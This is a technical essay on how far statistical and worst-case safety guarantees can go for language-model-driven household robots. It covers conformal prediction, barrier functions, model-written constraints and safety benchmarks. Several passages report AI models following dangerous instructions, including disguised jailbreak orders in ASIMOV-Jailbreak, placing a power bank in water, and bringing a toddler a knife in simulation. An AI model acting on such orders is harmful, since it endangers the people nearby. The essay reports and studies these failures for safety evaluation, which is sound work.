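Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in conditions if the engineer knows how much more or less common each situation has become. Suppose dim images make up 5% of the calibration data and 50% of the images in a new home. Each dim image gets a weight of 10 and each bright one a weight of 0.53. This works if dim images produce the same errors in both places and the calibration set contains enough of them. Weighting cannot correct for situations missing from the calibration data, such as a mirrored door.

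Distributionally robust methods need only a limit on the size of the shift, and their guarantee holds for every distribution within that limit. If no situation is more than five times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold. To guarantee 1% in use, the developer would have to show 0.2% in testing, which takes about 1,500 clean runs. If the limit is instead a total variation distance of 0.1, a tested rate of 1% could rise to as much as 11%. Someone has to justify the factor of five or the distance of 0.1, and no finite factor covers a situation that never occurred in testing.

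Adaptive conformal prediction needs no description of the shift. After each step, it checks whether the last error exceeded its bound and adjusts the permitted failure probability:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next bound. With a target miss rate of 5% and $\eta = 0.05$, at most 7% of 1,000 steps can be misses, however the conditions change.

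This result is strong for forecasting but weaker for preventing collisions, because it only limits the share of misses over a long period. After a hundred steps without a miss, the bound is so narrow that seven misses can follow in a row. When $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the bound becomes infinite and a robust planner has no permitted plan. The method also requires the true error after every step. A robot can compare its predicted position with a later measurement, but if it overlooks a glass table, it may have no evidence of the error until it hits the table.

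### The case for and against accepting statistics

The main argument for statistical guarantees is that nobody has a worst-case proof for a VLA, so the realistic alternative is no figure. Complete trials also capture failures from software errors, worn motors and other causes that a mathematical model leaves out. Even worst-case proofs for robots with cameras rely on perception bounds fitted to data, and stating the probability that such a bound is wrong would be more honest than omitting it.

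A worst-case requirement can also make a robot useless, for example if the robot has to allow for people who move at any speed. A limit on the failure rate lets the designer accept a very unlikely event without assuming it is impossible.

Statistical guarantees are hard to establish for serious injuries because the failure rates that matter are too low to test directly, and every software update requires new evidence. An average failure rate can also hide the fact that one household bears most of the risk. Changed conditions are a problem for both statistical and worst-case guarantees, but the assumptions of a worst-case proof are often easier to check. An engineer can measure a floor's friction and compare it with the proof's limit, but no single measurement shows whether a new home is exchangeable with the test homes, as a statistical guarantee assumes.

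These objections seem decisive against relying on a statistical guarantee for the VLA alone when a failure could seriously injure someone. They have less force if other parts of the robot limit the harm. Kojima and colleagues describe elastic actuators that absorb shocks and sensors that stop the robot on contact. If an injury requires both a camera-based filter and a contact sensor to fail, and each fails independently in fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous situations, both fail together in fewer than one in a million. About 3,000 failure-free trials of each component would support this with a joint confidence of at least 90%, instead of three million trials of the whole robot. The developer would have to stage the dangerous situations and show that the two failures are independent, since a shared power supply, for example, could disable both components at once.

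## Deciding what the constraints are

A worst-case proof and a count of failures both need a definition of failure. In a fenced factory cell, an engineer can write one in advance because the parts, tools and movements rarely change. But a robot that takes any instruction in any room has no complete list of constraints. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its first robot models built on Gemini, uses the term "semantic action safety" for the need to respect physical safety constraints in such open-ended settings.

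### Three tasks that defeat a simple rule

Suppose a robot carrying a kitchen knife past a person must keep its gripper at least 30 cm away. If a 20 cm blade points at the person, the tip can come within 10 cm. The rule could measure from the tip instead, but then the robot could never hand the knife to someone who asked for it. Whether a handover is acceptable also depends on who is asking. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hot coffee, which a robot should not hand to a child.

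A robot carrying a cup of water over a laptop could spill it and damage the laptop without touching it. The robot therefore has to keep the cup out of the space above the laptop if the cup contains liquid, which the camera may not show. That space must also be wider than the laptop, because water that spills from a cup moving at 0.5 m/s, 40 cm above the keyboard, takes 0.29 seconds to fall and lands 14 cm further along.

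A robot that helps someone stand up has to press against their body to support them. Supporting a third of an 80 kg person's weight takes about 260 N. Too much force in the wrong place can bruise or break a rib, but the person will fall if the robot gives too little support halfway up. A safety function that stops or withdraws the arm on contact could therefore injure them. The right range of force changes during the movement and depends on how strong the person is.

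Even routine tasks break simple rules. Wilkinson and colleagues note that, with their own filter, an object being picked up starts outside the safe set because it is resting on something, and the filter can only steer it back in. Someone has to decide which contacts don't count as collisions.

### Letting a model write the constraints

People can't list every hazard, so researchers have turned to language and vision models, which have learned much common sense about objects. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), Brunke, Zhang and colleagues build a labelled 3D map of the scene and ask a language model which situations would be unsafe, given what the robot is holding. The answers become conditions for a control barrier function (CBF). Some concern position, such as "not above the laptop", and remove a region from the safe set. Others concern behaviour, such as moving cautiously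 near a fragile object, or orientation, such as keeping the cup upright.

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) gives the model a much smaller role. Its system, AlphaAdj, sends a camera image to a vision-language model and asks how strongly the robot should yield to what it sees. To save time, the system averages the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of waiting for a written answer. If the model assigns 60% to the digit 8, 30% to 7 and 10% to 2, the caution score is 0.71. A higher score lowers the rate constant $\alpha$ in the CBF condition, so the robot approaches more slowly. Distance and speed set an upper limit on $\alpha$ that the model can't raise.

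The robot left 0.405 m more space for a person than for a harmless object when the geometry was identical. The answers took 0.158 seconds on average, while the filter kept running 60 times a second.

This design limits the damage from a wrong answer. If the filter's usual assumptions hold, its proof works for any positive $\alpha$, even one that varies over time, so the robot stays out of the obstacle whatever the model answers. The proof doesn't guarantee the extra space around a person. If the model mistakes a crouching child for a box, the robot leaves only as much space as it would for a box. Because the score changes only how the robot approaches obstacles that the filter already knows about, it can't express the rule about the laptop.

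Other systems use rules written in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses data to generate "constitutions", sets of rules that a model consults before it judges an action. The paper tests them on ASIMOV, a benchmark that includes questions drawn from hospital injury reports. On those questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo gave the desired answer about 90% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing. The best generated constitution reached 84.3% on the whole benchmark. These models are now old. The scores are also limited because a single percentage doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms.

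Translations into temporal logic can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Take "keep the tea away from the toddler until it has cooled", with $T$ as the tea's temperature in °C and $d$ as its distance from the toddler in metres. Two plausible translations are

$$\square\,(T > 45 \rightarrow d \ge 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (d \ge 1)\;\mathcal{U}\;(T \le 45) .$$

The first formula requires a distance of at least a metre from the toddler whenever the tea is hotter than 45 °C. The second requires it only until the tea first cools to 45 °C, so it no longer protects the toddler if someone reheats the tea. A verifier would accept either formula and prove that the robot obeys it. STeP translates instructions into such rules, but its 80% success rate doesn't separate translation errors from other causes of failure.

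The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of rules. If a model translates each rule correctly with 95% probability and a household has 20 rules, the chance that all of them are right is 36%, assuming the errors are independent.

### What the benchmarks measure

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both physical and semantic safety in simulation. For the physical part, the designers write the constraints as yes-or-no conditions, such as a minimum gap between robot and obstacle. The simulator checks these at every step, and any violation ends the run as a failure. The benchmark has 15 tasks in each of five categories, at three levels of difficulty. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, and π0.5 did best overall. In a separate test, two models that reason about robot tasks had to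 decide from an image and an instruction whether the action was safe.

| Test | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, success: grasping an object safely | 79% | 59% | 35% |
| π0.5, success: interacting with a person | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| π0.5, success: avoiding obstacles on a table | 58% | 63% | 57% |
| π0.5, success: avoiding a hand holding an object | 55% | 59% | 51% |
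| RoboBrain2.0, dangerous instructions refused | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| RynnBrain-CoP, dangerous instructions refused | 56% | 72% | 36% |

Collisions made up a minority of the physical failures. At the hardest level of the hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of runs and collided in 10%, so in the remaining 39% it mostly failed to finish, hesitating, swinging back and forth, or picking up the wrong object. A conventional planner with access to the simulator's exact geometry succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided.

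The refusal rates matter more for a model that is supposed to write constraints. The easiest level contains openly malicious instructions, the middle one physical hazards, and the hardest one subtle traps. At the hardest level, the better model accepted almost two thirds of the dangerous instructions. Each level has only five tasks, repeated ten times, so a rate of 20% could mean that the model always refused one task and never refused the other four. The test also counts only refusals of dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

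Google DeepMind has extended ASIMOV several times. The 2025 version added video and questions about the limits of particular robot bodies. Jindal and colleagues found that models still did worse on images and video than on text, didn't reliably follow a specific robot's limits, and lost accuracy when they had to answer quickly. A robot needs all these abilities at once. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores.

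The latest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, appeared in November 2026. It contains hundreds of orders that disguise an unsafe request, set in dozens of scenes. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the orders, up from 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The figures come from Google, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

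Results on real arms were much worse, though those tests used other models and undisguised requests. In September 2026, the company Robocurve asked robots to do five dangerous things, such as putting a power bank in a pot of water or a can of compressed air on a burner. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll. On the other four tasks, it and GPT-6 Astra together attempted what was asked in 158 of 160 trials. The doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so we can't tell from this test which prompted the refusals. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out that Robocurve used one wording per task. Other wordings might produce more refusals.

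One explanation is that a model can know a rule and still fail to recognise when it applies. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written tests but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this figure doesn't predict how often it would happen in a home. But the difference between the two tests means that a developer can't establish how reliable a model is at writing constraints by questioning it in text.

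### Is the guarantee only as good as the model?

The argument against letting a model write the constraints is that a proof only shows that the robot satisfies the constraints as written. If the model left one out, the robot can satisfy all the others and still hurt someone. If a model overlooks 5% of hazards, for example, even a flawless filter can't protect people from those, so the guarantee against harm is no stronger than the model's ability to identify hazards.

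This is right for hazards that only the model can identify, but it doesn't hold for every constraint. Let $\mathcal{S}_{\text{fixed}}$ be the states and control inputs that the engineer's own rules permit, and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{model}}$ those that the model permits. If the robot must stay within

$$\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{S}_{\text{fixed}} \cap \mathcal{S}_{\text{model}},$$

a mistake by the model can't remove any of the engineer's rules. Filters that let a network exempt the target object from collision avoidance don't have this property. Adding constraints can also cause trouble. If the model recognises the laptop only when the cup is already above it, the robot is suddenly outside its permitted set and needs a safe way back.

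How much protection $\mathcal{S}_{\text{fixed}}$ can provide depends on how many harms an engineer can rule out without interpreting the scene. Force and speed are the best candidates. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates contact limits that first appeared in the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066. For the chest, the specification permits 140 N if the robot presses a person against something, and 280 N in a brief impact. It treats the body as a spring of stiffness $k$ that absorbs the energy of the collision:

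$$\tfrac12\,\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_{\text{person}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}\right)^{-1}$$

The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. For a robot whose moving parts act like a mass of 10 kg, $\mu$ is then 8 kg and the speed limit is 0.63 m/s. The robot's software can enforce this limit without a camera or a language model.

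However, the limits assume blunt contact. The highest sustained pressure the specification permits anywhere on the body is 300 N/cm², but a knife pressed with 5 N along 1 cm of an edge 0.01 mm wide produces 5,000 N/cm². The pressure limits also come from tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so they don't cover toddlers. And because the specification is written for accidental contact in a workplace, it permits only 210 N of sustained force on the back and shoulders, less than the 260 N needed to help someone stand. To apply a different limit when helping someone, the robot has to detect that it is helping, so the limit again depends on interpretation.

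Many hazards involve hardly any force. A slow, weak arm can put a power bank in water or pour bleach into ammonia. Fixed limits therefore give a strong guarantee against the robot striking or crushing someone, but almost none against harm from what it does with objects.

Safety standards also require the protective function to be reliable. Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps they found will let AI systems meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. Performance level d in that standard, a common requirement for robot safety functions, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot received one disguised dangerous order a day and followed 0.5% of them, as the ASIMOV-Jailbreak result would suggest, it would follow one about every 4,800 hours, roughly 200 times the allowed rate. Parada's announcement describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopping a robot when someone comes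 too close, and calls this a key requirement of the standards for robots that work alongside people. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that its models' ability to stop for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

### Approval by people and cautious defaults

A second reply to the argument is that people can approve the rules a model proposes. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* argues for rules that people can read and change, and doesn't propose a single set for everyone. Approval works well for catching wrong rules, such as one that lets a robot leave a knife on the edge of a table, but less well for catching missing rules, because the reviewer has to think of a hazard the rules don't mention.

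The number of rules is also a problem. In a home with 300 objects, there are 89,700 ways to pair a held object with another one nearby. Checking three spatial relations for each pair, at five seconds per case, would take a reviewer 374 hours. Sorting the objects into 30 categories reduces this to less than four hours, but a learned model then has to assign each object to its category. If the model classifies a can of compressed air as a drink, the rules approved for drinks will apply to it and permit the wrong actions.

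Approval also has to be specific to the robot and the site. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a rule about hot drinks may suit an office but not a nursery.

Cautious defaults could cover whatever the rules leave out. The robot could treat every unfamiliar liquid as hot and every unfamiliar object as fragile, and ask a person when unsure. It would then miss fewer dangers but interrupt people unnecessarily more often, which does less damage but quickly becomes annoying. A robot that makes 200 movements a day and wrongly stops 5% of them interrupts its owner ten times a day, and the owner may start to approve everything.

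The default also requires the robot to recognise what is unfamiliar, including combinations of ordinary objects that are dangerous only together, such as a power bank and a pot of water. Stopping can also do harm, for instance when the robot is holding up a person halfway out of a chair.

Approval and defaults are still useful because an approved rule stays the same until someone changes it, whereas a model queried about each new scene may give different answers. Both measures make harm less likely, but only the fixed limits support a worst-case guarantee.

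### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to build AI systems around explicit proofs. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

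Robust constrained control already has this structure. The dynamics and the uncertainty set are the world model, the constraints are the specification, and the theorem about tubes or barriers is the basis for verification. The proposal extends this structure to systems far more general than a robot with a fixed task. Its main attraction is that nobody has to trust the AI that produces a plan, because a large model could search for a plan and a proof, and a small program could check the proof. People would still have to examine the world model and the specification, but they could read both, unlike the weights of a VLA.

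Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees nothing about the physical world unless the world model it relies on is accurate enough. We often lack such models for the harms people care about, especially those involving human bodies, and it is also hard to measure the starting conditions in enough detail. For the robot carrying tea, the world model would have to include how a toddler moves, how far hot liquid splashes and how skin burns.

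Supporters can answer that a world model can be inexact if, like an uncertainty set, it gives a range wide enough to contain the truth. A monitor can then hand control to a backup when observations fall outside that range. This works for a floor's friction but less well for a toddler's movements, because a range that includes every possible movement may leave the robot no permitted plan. The monitor may also react too late.

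Making the specification more complete also makes verification depend more on the world model. "The robot must not cause a fire" covers the power bank in the pot, the can on the burner and hazards nobody has thought of, but verifying it requires a model of batteries, pressurised cans and everything else in the kitchen that can burn. "No electronics in water" is much easier to verify because the robot only has to recognise electronics and water, but it doesn't cover the can. A verifier can check either rule against a world model, but it can't detect that the second rule omits the can on the burner.
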